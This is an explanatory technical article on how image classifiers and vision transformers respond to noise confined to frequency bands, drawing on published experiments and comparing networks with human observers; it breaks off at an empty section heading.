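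For a linear classifier, the effect of white noise depends only on the length of $w$ relative to the score. Two classifiers with the same scores and weight vectors of the same length therefore do equally well under white noise, even if they spread their weights differently over frequencies. Because the variance ratios average to 1, either every band is exactly as harmful as white noise or at least one band is more harmful. A sweep over all bands at equal norm will therefore find a weak spot in almost any linear classifier, so the interesting result is how much more harmful than white noise the worst band is.

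### From error rates to distances

For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the smallest adversarial perturbation lies along $w$, and its norm is the distance from the image to the boundary, which equals the score divided by $|w|$. Ford and colleagues point out that the error rate under Gaussian noise determines this distance. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes 1% errors, the boundary is about 0.23 away. On a colour CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that noise has a typical norm of 5.5, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For most of the images they tested on real networks, the distance was close to this linear prediction.

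Fawzi and colleagues compared robustness to worst-case perturbations and to random noise on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 5s. With images scaled to a norm of 1, the smallest perturbation that changed the answer had an average norm of 0.08, while random noise needed a norm of 0.97 to change 1% of answers. The images have 784 pixels, so the normal distribution predicts a ratio of $\sqrt{784}/2.33$, or about 12, between the two norms. That puts the random-noise norm at about 0.96, close to the measured value. For two nonlinear (polynomial) classifiers, the ratios were 11 and 10.

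Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved a general version for Gaussian noise of any shape. Let $\Sigma$ be the noise's covariance matrix, scaled so that the expected energy is 1. The norm needed to change the answer with a given small probability is then, up to a constant that depends on the probability, the distance to the boundary times

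$$\frac{|w|}{|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w|}$$

This factor is $\sqrt d$ for white noise and $\sqrt m\,|w|/|Pw|$ for band noise. In the example above, it is 32 for white noise, 9.5 for the low band and 100 for the high band.

Structure alone does not make noise harmful. Franceschi and colleagues expect a factor near $\sqrt d$ for most noise shapes, provided the weights have no particular relation to the noise. They tested this on 30,000 ImageNet images and the convolutional network VGG-19, using noise confined to nearly white pixels. Most results fell within a factor of two of $\sqrt d$, as predicted. The exceptions were images with many white pixels, where the network sometimes tolerated more noise than the upper limit. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise misses what the network uses. Noise in the high-frequency band is harmless for a similar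 reason.

### Worst-case noise in a random subspace

A related result is easy to confuse with the dilution effect. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, pick $m$ random directions and look for the smallest perturbation, built only from those directions, that changes the answer. They call this "semi-random" noise, because chance picks the subspace and an optimiser picks the pattern inside it. For a linear classifier, the norm of the perturbation is close to

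$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r$$

where $r$ is the distance to the boundary. With 1% of all directions available, the smallest harmful pattern is only about 10 times as large as the smallest one overall.

The formula also works well for the deep networks tested. With 1% of the directions, the measured norm was on average 1.04 times the predicted norm for two ImageNet networks, 1.10 times for a small network on CIFAR-10 and 1.05 times for the same kind of network on handwritten digits. In a demonstration, an imperceptible combination of only shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed a network's answer to "pineapple".

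Band noise differs from this in two ways. The tester draws the pattern at random instead of searching for the worst one, which raises the required norm by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. The tester also chooses the band, so the band's share of the squared weights need not be close to $m/d$, the approximate share for a random subspace. The table shows the effect of both differences for the two bands from the example. For random noise, it lists the norm at which a one-standard-deviation change in score just reaches the boundary. All values are multiples of $r$.

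| Noise | 9 coefficients | 500 coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst pattern in a random subspace | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| Worst pattern in the chosen band | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Random noise in a random subspace | 32 | 32 |
| Random noise in the chosen band | 9.5 | 100 |

Random noise in a random subspace is typically no more harmful than white noise, whatever the subspace's size, so the square-root formula doesn't explain why band noise exposes failures. Band noise exposes failures that white noise misses only if the band contains more than its share of the weights.

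### What curvature changes

The boundary of a neural network is curved. Random noise must be much larger than $r$ to cross it, and most of that noise is sideways, parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend has a large effect. If the boundary has a radius of curvature $R$, it bends by about $e^2/2R$ at a sideways distance of $e$. With $R=1{,}000r$ and noise of norm $32r$, the bend is about half of $r$. Noise crosses the boundary more often than the flat formula predicts if the boundary bends towards the image, and less often if it bends away.

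Fawzi and colleagues' proof for curved boundaries covers noise restricted to $m$ of the $d$ input directions. When $m$ is large, it requires $r/R$ to be below about $0.2\,m/d$, where $r$ is the distance to the boundary and $R$ is the boundary's radius of curvature. If the noise can use 1% of the directions, the radius must be at least about 500 times the distance. The researchers could not measure the full curvature of their networks' boundaries, but they plotted two-dimensional slices along random directions and found the boundaries nearly flat, except where the regions of three classes meet.

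However, slices along random directions can miss bending in other directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network was close to an image. The boundary curved notably more in the subspaces spanned by these directions than in random ones. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network) made the boundary flatter, and the training method mattered much more than architecture or accuracy.

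In ordinarily trained networks, the average bend was away from the image, which by itself would make random noise less harmful than the flat formula predicts. Paiton and colleagues did not measure frequency bands, but a band that a network is very sensitive to probably resembles the subspaces they studied more than it resembles random ones, so the flat formula is least reliable for the bands testers care about most.

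The measured distances to the boundary also support the idea that sensitivity extends over many directions at once. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as more directions were added, and it usually stayed small between the directions already found. If harmful patterns were isolated points, random noise in a well-chosen band would hardly ever hit one.

### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to waves

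The dilution effect works for any set of directions. The special role of frequencies comes from convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so a filter can only change a wave's strength and phase. For a filter $h$ on a row of $N$ pixels that wraps around at the ends,

$$\sum_j h[j]\,e^{2\pi i k(n-j)/N}=H[k]\,e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

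where $H[k]=\sum_j h[j]e^{-2\pi i kj/N}$ is the filter's gain at frequency $k$.

A filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours turns the constant part of the eight-pixel row with two bright dots into zero, doubles the two-cycle wave and quadruples the four-cycle wave. White noise grows by a factor of 2.4 on average. Gains multiply across layers, so a small difference in gain between frequencies can become large in a deep network. After five such layers, the four-cycle wave has grown 1,024-fold and white noise about 430-fold.

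Tsuzuku and Sato proved this for whole networks of convolutional layers without activation functions, the nonlinear steps that normally follow each layer. For a given norm, the input pattern that changes the output most is a single wave, which may have a different strength and phase in each colour channel. The result still holds with normalisation layers, and with a skip connection that adds the input to the output. If a layer keeps only every second pixel, waves above the new, lower frequency limit become identical to slower ones. The pattern that changes the output most is then a mixture of a few waves that become identical in this way.

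Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a linear explanation of adversarial perturbations in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If every one of $n$ pixels changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the score changes by $\epsilon n$ times the average size of a weight. With enough pixels, changes that are individually invisible add up to a different answer. Tsuzuku and Sato built on this explanation by working out what such patterns look like in a convolutional network.

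The theorem has three limitations. It assumes that images wrap around at the edges, an assumption that doesn't hold for most networks. It leaves out activation functions and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. And it measures how much the layers' output changes, not whether the predicted class changes. For example, if a fully linear network of this kind ended by averaging its output over all positions, as many real networks do, every wave except the constant one would cancel, leaving the prediction unchanged. Only experiments could show whether the idea carries over to real networks.

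### The experiments of Tsuzuku and Sato

Tsuzuku and Sato added a single wave to test images and measured the fool ratio, the percentage of predictions that changed. This differs from an accuracy drop because it also counts wrong answers that become right or change to another wrong answer. For comparison, they added random noise with the same limit on how much any pixel could change. The table gives the results for a limit of 10/255, or about 0.04.

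| Dataset and network | Random noise | One chosen wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 6.8% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.4% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 8.5% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG | 11.5% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% |

These networks are from 2018 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, but the effect persists in newer models. In 2025, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues added band-limited noise of constant variance to images given to multimodal language models. Accuracy fell more when the noise was at frequencies where the models' contrast sensitivity was high than where it was low.

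The comparison in the table favours the waves because Tsuzuku and Sato chose especially harmful frequencies. On CIFAR-10, they used the worst frequency for each network. On ImageNet, they used the frequency with the highest average fool ratio across all four networks. They did not select the random noise this way. The table therefore shows how much harm a wave can do, but doesn't measure the effect of a typical one. Still, the chosen waves were not isolated cases, since on the small-image datasets Tsuzuku and Sato found hundreds of frequencies to which the networks were sensitive.

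Under the same per-pixel limit, a wave also has a larger norm than random noise. A wave with a peak of $\epsilon$ has about 1.5 times the energy of random values spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, but this can't explain why the wave changes more predictions. On ImageNet, doubling the limit for random noise gave it well over twice the energy of the wave, yet it changed only 16.1% of ResNet's predictions, against 38.7% for the wave. The wave was also identical in all three colour channels, but this doesn't matter much. Even if the random noise was independent in each channel, the doubled version would have put roughly as much energy into brightness as the wave did.

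Two other comparisons support the link to convolution. Changing a single pixel by the maximum amount altered almost no predictions, even though on CIFAR-10 this change had roughly the same norm as a wave. A network without convolutions, in which every unit connects to every pixel, mostly lacked the sensitivity to particular frequencies.

The harmful frequencies were also clustered, which the theorem doesn't predict. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the small size of the filters. A 3×3 filter has too few weights to treat neighbouring frequencies very differently, so its gain varies smoothly with frequency. Testers can therefore cover a whole sensitive region with a band of moderate width.

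On handwritten digits, though, the wave changed almost no predictions by three of the four convolutional networks, and on photographs of house numbers it changed fewer than one in a thousand of VGG's predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the digits are so easy and uniform that networks learn the true signal better. They also attribute the lower fool ratios of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling, but VGG normally has max-pooling too, and it was among the most sensitive networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

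### How filter size shapes the weights

Convolution explains why a network's sensitivity depends on frequency, but not which frequencies matter most. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju et al., 2020) argues that small filters push a network towards high frequencies. A filter only a few pixels wide cannot respond to just a narrow range of frequencies, because of the same trade-off that limits wavelets. Its energy has to spread across many frequency coefficients, and most of those available are high-frequency.

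To test this, they hid a faint low-, medium- or high-frequency signal in the CIFAR-10 training and test images, using a different signal for each class. A network that learned the signal could classify nearly every image. All their linear networks learned the low-frequency signal. With the high-frequency signal, a three-layer network with small filters reached 98% accuracy, while one with filters as wide as the image reached 41%, about what linear networks score with no hidden signal. A network with small filters that varied across the image reached 55%. The bias therefore seems to require filters that are both small and the same across the image.

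Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which have no such convolutions, and a convolutional network with similar accuracy. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the convolutional network. The transformers were no less vulnerable overall, so changing the architecture shifted the weakness toward lower frequencies without reducing it.

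At equal noise norm, a model's fragility to noise in a frequency band depends on its weights' energy per coefficient in that band, not their total energy there. If a classifier spread its squared weights evenly over all coefficients, 72% would lie in the top octave of a 32×32 image, but noise in that octave would do no more harm than white noise of the same norm.

### Predicting sensitivity from the gradient

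A deep network has no single weight vector, but for very small changes its gradient plays the same role. If $f$ is the network's score or its error and $g$ is the gradient at image $x$,

$$f(x+z)\approx f(x)+g\cdot z$$

and the dilution formulas apply with $g$ in place of $w$. The Fourier transform of $g$ then shows how sensitive the network is at every frequency, without adding any noise at all.

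Krishnamachari and colleagues turned this into a measure they call Fourier sensitivity. They average the gradient over the three colour channels, take its Fourier transform, and add up the squared coefficients in each ring of equal frequency, then divide by the total, leaving out frequency zero. The result, $P_k$, is the share of the gradient's energy at $k$ cycles per image, averaged over 1,000 images. It requires only one gradient per image, far less computation than a full heat map.

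$P_k$ is a sum over a ring, not an average, and this is easy to misread. In a 32×32 image, the ring at 15 cycles has about 12 times as many coefficients as the ring at 1 cycle, so a gradient that looked like white noise would seem to peak at high frequencies. To predict the harm of band noise relative to white noise of equal norm, one has to correct for the number of coefficients:

$$\text{variance ratio}\approx\frac{d}{m}\sum_{k\in B}P_k$$

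with $d$ counting every coefficient except frequency zero.

The measured profiles depend on the data and the training. Ordinary networks had most of their sensitivity at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on images of house numbers. On ImageNet, their sensitivity covered a wide range of frequencies and peaked in the middle. Adversarially trained networks peaked at low frequencies on all three datasets. This result is more convincing because there are more high-frequency coefficients, which would favour a peak at high frequencies.

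Krishnamachari and colleagues checked the measure by adding single waves to the test images. The ordinary network made the most errors with medium- to high-frequency waves on CIFAR-10 and with low- to medium-frequency waves on house numbers, in line with the gradients. They also found that adversarial perturbations have the same spectra as the gradients, but this is weaker evidence because the attacks follow the gradient by design.

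The most obvious limit of the method is the strength of the noise, because the gradient describes infinitesimal changes and a robustness test uses large ones. Even for locally flat boundaries, the theorem of Franceschi and colleagues uses the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary, which can differ from the gradient at the image itself.

Confident answers are another problem because gradients often vanish when the score is near its maximum, as Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Strikes Back*. Dividing the profile by its total, as Krishnamachari and colleagues do, keeps its shape but discards its size. An image right next to the decision boundary then counts no more than one that no realistic noise could push across it. Two networks with identical profiles can also have very different error rates, because the profile contains no information about margins.

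Some of the high-frequency energy in gradients may be an artefact of max-pooling, which passes the gradient only through the largest pixel in each window and so leaves a checkerboard pattern. Muzellec and colleagues found that high-frequency energy jumped at each max-pooling step in a ResNet50, even before training, and that average-pooling reduced it. When they removed the high frequencies from the gradient, it predicted changes in the network's output almost as well as before. A tester who sees a high-frequency peak in the gradient should therefore confirm it by testing the model with high-frequency noise.

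Finally, the gradient misses any response that doesn't depend on the sign of a pattern. Suppose a unit detects fine texture by squaring the strength $c$ of the four-cycle wave in the eight-pixel row. Its gradient with respect to $c$ is $2c$, so if the row has no such wave, the gradient is zero and predicts no sensitivity to that frequency. But adding a four-cycle wave of strength $a$, with either sign, raises the output by $a^2$, so noise at that frequency would create a false texture.

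## What have frequency sweeps found in image models?

In 2019, Yin and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers with noise at frequencies across the spectrum and found them fragile at all but the very lowest. Training on noisy or adversarially altered images removed much of the fragility at high frequencies but made the networks less robust at the lowest ones. Later results are mostly consistent with these findings at high frequencies, but the loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies seems to be avoidable. How a network's robustness varies with frequency also depends on its training images.

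### How to read a Fourier heat map

The colour of each cell in a heat map shows the error rate when one wave is added to the images. Frequency is zero at the centre and increases with distance from it. A cell's direction from the centre gives the wave's orientation, so cells directly to the right represent waves that vary from left to right and look like vertical stripes.

Almost every wave appears twice, in opposite cells, so a 32×32 map has only 514 distinct patterns. If the tester measures opposite cells separately, at the same phase, any difference between them is due to chance, so these differences can be used to estimate how noisy the map is. Yin and colleagues used 1,000 random test images for their CIFAR-10 maps, so differences of one or two points between cells could be due to chance. Their maps should also be roughly symmetric from left to right, because training on mirrored copies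 of the images should make the networks about equally sensitive to stripes leaning left and right.

The area of a coloured region is a poor guide to its importance, because frequencies above 8 cycles fill about four fifths of a 32×32 map. An average over all cells is biased towards high frequencies for the same reason.

The error rates shown by the colours also include mistakes that the network makes without any noise. A network with 13% error on clean images can't have a cell much below 13%, even if the waves barely affect it. Comparing sensitivity between networks therefore requires subtracting each network's clean error.

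The norm of the waves matters as well. The results of Yin and colleagues on ImageNet show how quickly the damage grows:

| Norm | Peak of the stripes (pixel range 0 to 1) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.7 | 0.10 | Accuracy can fall below 30% |
| 24 | 0.15 | Accuracy falls below 10% for certain waves |
| 40 | 0.25 | Error is at least 95% in a large area around the centre |

At a noise norm of 15.7, error is lowest at the centre of the map. At a norm of 40, error in a large area around the centre is close to the 99.9% of random guessing, so the map shows little difference between frequencies there.

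A map may show only part of the spectrum. The ImageNet maps at norm 15.7 show the central 63×63 square, which contains about 8% of all the cells. The square stops at 31 cycles along each axis, while a 224-pixel image can hold 112. Along an axis, the highest frequency shown therefore has a period of about 7 pixels, whereas the finest possible stripes have a period of 2.

### How training changes the profile

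Yin and colleagues compared versions of two convolutional networks, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and between 0 and 0.4 for ImageNet. They also used AutoAugment, a collection of image transformations that an automated search had selected for clean accuracy, but removed its changes to brightness and contrast because these also appear in the corruption benchmarks.

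| Training | Clean error, CIFAR-10 | Clean error, ImageNet | Heat map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 23.8% | Low error only near the centre |
| Gaussian noise | 6.3% | 25.8% | Much better than ordinary at high frequencies, worse at the lowest |
| Adversarial | 12.8% | – | Much better than ordinary at high frequencies, worse at the lowest |
| AutoAugment | 3.1% | 22.8% | On ImageNet, the largest area of low error around the centre |

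The CIFAR-10 maps used waves of norm 4, and band noise of norm 8 gave the same pattern. In the narrowest low band, 3 coefficients wide, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one.

The ordinary network had some of that advantage before any noise was added. On clean images, it made only 59% as many errors as the noise-trained network and 29% as many as the adversarially trained one. After subtracting the clean errors, its accuracy still dropped less than the noise-trained network's. It also dropped less than the adversarially trained network's if that network's error under the noise was above about 18%, which seems likely with noise this strong. The advantage is narrow, though, because the band contains only changes in overall brightness and waves with at most one cycle in each direction.

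According to Yin and colleagues, the trade-off arises because white noise hides more of a photograph's fine detail than of its broad shapes, so a network that trains on noisy images learns to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. In line with this, they found that training with "fog noise", which has most of its energy at low frequencies, made a network more robust to low-frequency waves, although it became worse at classifying images with the fog corruption itself.

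They also made heat maps for the inside of the network. For layer $h$, each cell is the average change in the layer's output,

$$Z_h[i,j]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\big\|z_h(X^{(\ell)})-z_h(\widetilde X^{(\ell)}_{i,j})\big\|$$

where $z_h$ is the output of the layer and $\widetilde X_{i,j}$ is the image with the wave added. This needs no labels, and it picks up changes too small to alter the answer. The units differ from layer to layer, so one can compare the pattern of two layers but not the size of the values.

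A popular idea for defending against adversarial perturbations is to remove high frequencies from the input, for example by JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues point out that, in these maps, the ordinary network made many errors even under random waves at most lower frequencies. An attacker restricted to those frequencies should easily find perturbations that work, so removing high frequencies is not enough.

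The trade-off between high and low frequencies isn't inevitable. In *AUGMIX*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained networks on blends of differently altered copies of each image. The alterations included rotation and fewer colour levels, but no noise or blur. An extra term in the training objective penalised the network if its answers differed between the original and two blends. The researchers made 32×32 heat maps for three Wide ResNets, testing each wave on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

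The ordinary network was robust at low frequencies, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies, where random guessing would give 90%. Cutout, a training method that hides a square of each image, left a similar weakness. The network trained with AugMix stayed robust at low frequencies and was much more robust than the others at middle and high frequencies. Its error on clean images was 4.9%, against 5.2% for the ordinary network. AugMix provided most of the high-frequency robustness that noise training does, without using noise and without losing robustness at the lowest frequencies.

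### How the dataset changes the profile

Those CIFAR-10 networks were all trained on the same photographs. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both datasets have 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and both heat maps used waves of norm 4. Each cell shows the error on 1,000 test images that the network had classified correctly before the noise was added, so clean errors don't affect the maps.

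The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network was sensitive only to low ones. This matches the spectra of the images, since SVHN's energy is concentrated at low frequencies and CIFAR-10's extends over more of the spectrum. A digit a few pixels wide is still readable after heavy smoothing, and its fine detail provides little information about which digit it is.

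The two networks also had different designs, a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and one similar to VGG for SVHN, so Bernhard and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the data. Other evidence suggests that the data is the more likely cause. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same contrast in the gradients of their networks, and the VGG that Tsuzuku and Sato tested was among the most sensitive to waves on CIFAR-10 but almost unaffected by them on SVHN. Bernhard and colleagues also found that changing only the images changed the profile. The more they smoothed the photographs used to train CIFAR-10 networks, the less sensitive the networks were to high frequencies.

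A claim such as "convolutional networks are fragile at high frequencies" should therefore specify the dataset. For a new kind of image, such as X-rays or satellite pictures, the CIFAR-10 profile is at best a first guess.

### Vision transformers

Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about which noise frequencies transformers are vulnerable to. Park and Kim found that a vision transformer was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and a ResNet to high-frequency noise. They argue that attention weakens high frequencies by averaging over the image, while convolutions amplify them. However, *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* found that ViT-B, a standard transformer, was highly sensitive to high-frequency noise.

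The studies may disagree partly because they use "high" for different frequencies. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) follows the ImageNet procedure of Yin and colleagues, so its map also ends at 31 cycles along each axis. That is $0.28\pi$ on Park and Kim's scale, where $\pi$ is the highest frequency, so the frequencies it calls high fall in the lowest third of Park and Kim's range. A transformer that is most fragile at around 25 cycles would fit both studies' descriptions.

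Another difference is that Park and Kim compare two kinds of network, while the heat map compares frequencies within one network. A transformer can therefore be more robust to fine noise than a ResNet and still make more errors at 30 cycles than at 3.

The same 2022 study trained a second ViT-B with HAT, a method that makes adversarial changes to the high-frequency part of the training images. This made the network more robust, especially to noise at high frequencies. Clean accuracy also rose from 82.0% to 83.1% with 1.7 times the computation, while ordinary training with the same computation reached 82.5%. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' noise training had lowered their ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by about 2 points.

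### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent numbers come from Kihara and colleagues, who in September 2026 tested convolutional networks on ImageNet with noise in eleven frequency bands. Their main question was what a network learns from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while also making it imitate a teacher network trained on event data. For comparison, they trained other ResNet-34s with Gaussian noise, adversarial perturbations, repainted photographs from Stylized-ImageNet, or a teacher trained only on edge maps (line drawings that software extracts from photographs).

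The table gives accuracy in percent under noise in the highest frequency band, centred at $0.95\pi$. On a 224-pixel image, this noise appears as stripes and textures nearly as fine as the pixels allow. Drops are in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | With noise | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 44.3 | 29.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 58.2 | 16.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0 | 64.5 | 1.5 |
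| With Stylized-ImageNet | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 |
| Event teacher and labels | 69.7 | 57.5 | 12.2 |
| Event teacher only | 53.5 | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Edge-map teacher and labels | 71.1 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary, stronger recipe | 75.9 | 50.6 | 25.3 |
| Event teacher and labels, stronger recipe | 70.8 | 49.7 | 21.1 |

Two of the 2019 findings clearly hold here: the ordinary network is fragile at high frequencies, and both noise training and adversarial training help a great deal. Adversarial training almost eliminates the drop in accuracy under noise but, as in 2019, greatly reduces accuracy on clean images.

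The stronger recipe is a better test of whether old training methods alone cause the fragility. It uses 300 epochs (passes through the training images), several kinds of altered images, and other standard improvements. The drop shrinks from 29.6 points to 25.3, so most of it remains.

The same rows show why it's risky to rank networks by their drops alone. The network that learned only from the event teacher has the second smallest drop in the table, 7.7 points, but under noise it is barely more accurate than the ordinary network. Its drop is small partly because it started from a lower accuracy. Kihara and colleagues say that the event teacher's advantage at high frequencies survives the stronger recipe. With that recipe, the event-trained network's drop is 4.2 points smaller than the ordinary network's, but its clean accuracy is 5.1 points lower, so it is slightly less accurate under noise.

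Below $0.5\pi$, the networks with and without the event teacher differed less. This is little evidence for or against the third 2019 finding, worse results at the lowest frequencies, because the noise there was weak. If the stated strength of 0.2 is the standard deviation before filtering, the noise has a norm of about 19.5 per channel in the highest band but only 4.5 in the band from 0 to $0.1\pi$. Because the noise was not equally strong in every band, we also can't tell from these results which frequencies hurt a given network most.

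A rough comparison with Yin and colleagues' 2019 results suggests that ImageNet networks are not most vulnerable to noise in the finest detail. The most harmful waves in that study, with a norm of 15.7 and no more than 31 cycles along each axis, could lower a network's accuracy by more than 40 points. Kihara and colleagues' fine noise was probably stronger, but it lowered the ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy by about 30 points. This difference is not conclusive, because a wave chosen as the worst is naturally more harmful than random noise in a band. However, Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that gradients on ImageNet peak at middle frequencies.

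Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a recent heat map of a transformer in *FastDINOv2*. DINOv2 is a method for training vision transformers without labels. They trained one small DINOv2 network in the usual way on 50,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes, and a second with a faster procedure. This procedure uses half-size images for the first three quarters of training, then full-size images with a square of Gaussian noise in each. For testing, they froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 78.6% and 78.4%.

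The second network made far fewer errors at low frequencies, near the centre of the map, and fewer at medium and high frequencies, but more in a range that Zhang and colleagues call mid-to-high. So training with noise doesn't have to increase errors at low frequencies, at least when the noise covers only part of the image and follows a phase of training on small images. The map can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the small images. It is also based on only 500 images, and these networks were trained on far less data than the DINOv2 models in general use, which learned from 142 million images.

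Compressing a network can change its profile too. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, pruned (removed) 90% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and made heat maps before and after. They compared three existing pruning methods with their own. The last two columns give the relative increase in error under single waves, compared with the unpruned network.

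| Pruning method | Clean error | Increase, low frequencies | Increase, high frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.9% | – | – |
| OBD | 6.4% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| HAP | 4.2% | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| AdaSAP | 10.4% | 12.5% | 15.3% |
| New method | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

OBD and HAP appear to increase error mainly at low frequencies, but the increases are percentages of the unpruned network's error. If that error is lower near the centre, as in the maps of Yin and colleagues, a 10% increase there may mean fewer additional mistakes than a 4% increase further out. OBD raised the error on clean images by 64% but the average error over the whole heat map by only 5%, so the unpruned network must make far more errors on images with the waves added than on clean ones. On clean images, the increase was 2.5 percentage points. If it was about the same with the waves added, the unpruned network was already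 wrong on about half of those images.

The evidence is less direct for the large pretrained encoders that many current systems use. CLIP is a family of encoders trained to match images with captions. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measured the gradients of four CLIP encoders on ImageNet and found 89% to 95% of the energy at middle and high frequencies. Most coefficients are at those frequencies, so this result does not by itself show strong sensitivity to fine detail. If the low band reached a third of the way to the maximum frequency along each axis, it would contain 11% of the coefficients, and a gradient with its energy spread evenly across all coefficients would have 11% of its energy there. Three of the four encoders had 10% to 11% in the low band, so whether they are unusually sensitive to high frequencies depends on exactly where the band ends.

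Filtering experiments show that such encoders pick up fine detail. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed everything below 32 cycles per image and trained simple classifiers on what was left. The classifiers kept 49% of their clean accuracy with CLIP and 65% with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. An encoder that passes on fine detail could well pass on fine noise too, but only a noise sweep at a stated norm would show how much that noise lowers accuracy.

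## How do people and models compare under the same band noise?

People can recognise objects through band noise that makes image classifiers fail, and only noise in a fairly narrow frequency range stops people from recognising them. The main evidence is a 2023 masking experiment by Subramanian and colleagues. Its broad finding is convincing, but its exact figures for the range's width are much less certain.

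### Measuring a threshold

A test at one noise strength can hide differences between people and models, so testers measure a threshold in each band instead:

1. Add noise in one band at several strengths and measure accuracy at each.
2. Fit a falling curve to accuracy against strength, or interpolate between the measurements.
3. Read off the strength at which accuracy is 50%.
4. Repeat for the other bands and plot the thresholds against frequency.

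The imaginary model from the discussion of noise strength has a threshold of about 9 in the low band and just under 3 in the high band, so it tolerates about three times as much low-frequency noise. Measuring thresholds means the tester doesn't have to guess in advance which severity will be informative.

With 16 possible answers, guessing gives about 6%, so 50% is roughly halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Accuracy usually changes quickly there, which makes the threshold easier to locate. But a model with 55% accuracy on noise-free images reaches the threshold after losing only 5 points. An alternative threshold is half of each model's noise-free accuracy.

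This procedure is critical band masking, which Solomon and Pelli used for letters. The range of frequencies with low thresholds is the observer's frequency channel.

### The 2023 experiment

Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people, recruited online, and 76 networks on 1,100 grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The noise came in seven octave-wide bands and four strengths (standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16). People had 50 practice trials with feedback and could look at the images for as long as they liked. For the networks, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

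They then numbered the bands from 0 to 6 and the thresholds from 0 (even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%) to 4 (the weakest noise was enough), and fitted a bell curve:

$$f(b)=A\,e^{-(b-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $b$ is the band's number, $A$ is the height of the peak, $\mu$ is its position and $\sigma$ sets the width. The channel's centre is $1.75\times2^{\mu}$ cycles per image, and its width at half height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves.

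The human channel was 1.0 octave wide and centred on about 40 cycles per image, while the reported widths for networks ranged from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. The table converts three of the published fits back into thresholds, expressed as noise standard deviations. EfficientNet-L2 has the narrowest network channel among the published fits, and ResNet-50 is a more typical network.

| Band centre (cycles per image) | People | EfficientNet-L2 | ResNet-50 |
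| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.75 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 3.5 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 7 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 14 | above 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 56 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Finest band | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Channel width | 1.0 octave | 2.3 octaves | 4.0 octaves |

Both networks failed at lower noise levels than people at 28 and 56 cycles. They also failed in at least one band where people did not fail even under the strongest noise. Since people and networks saw the same kind of noisy image, these differences don't depend on how the researchers matched the bands.

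### How reliable are the widths?

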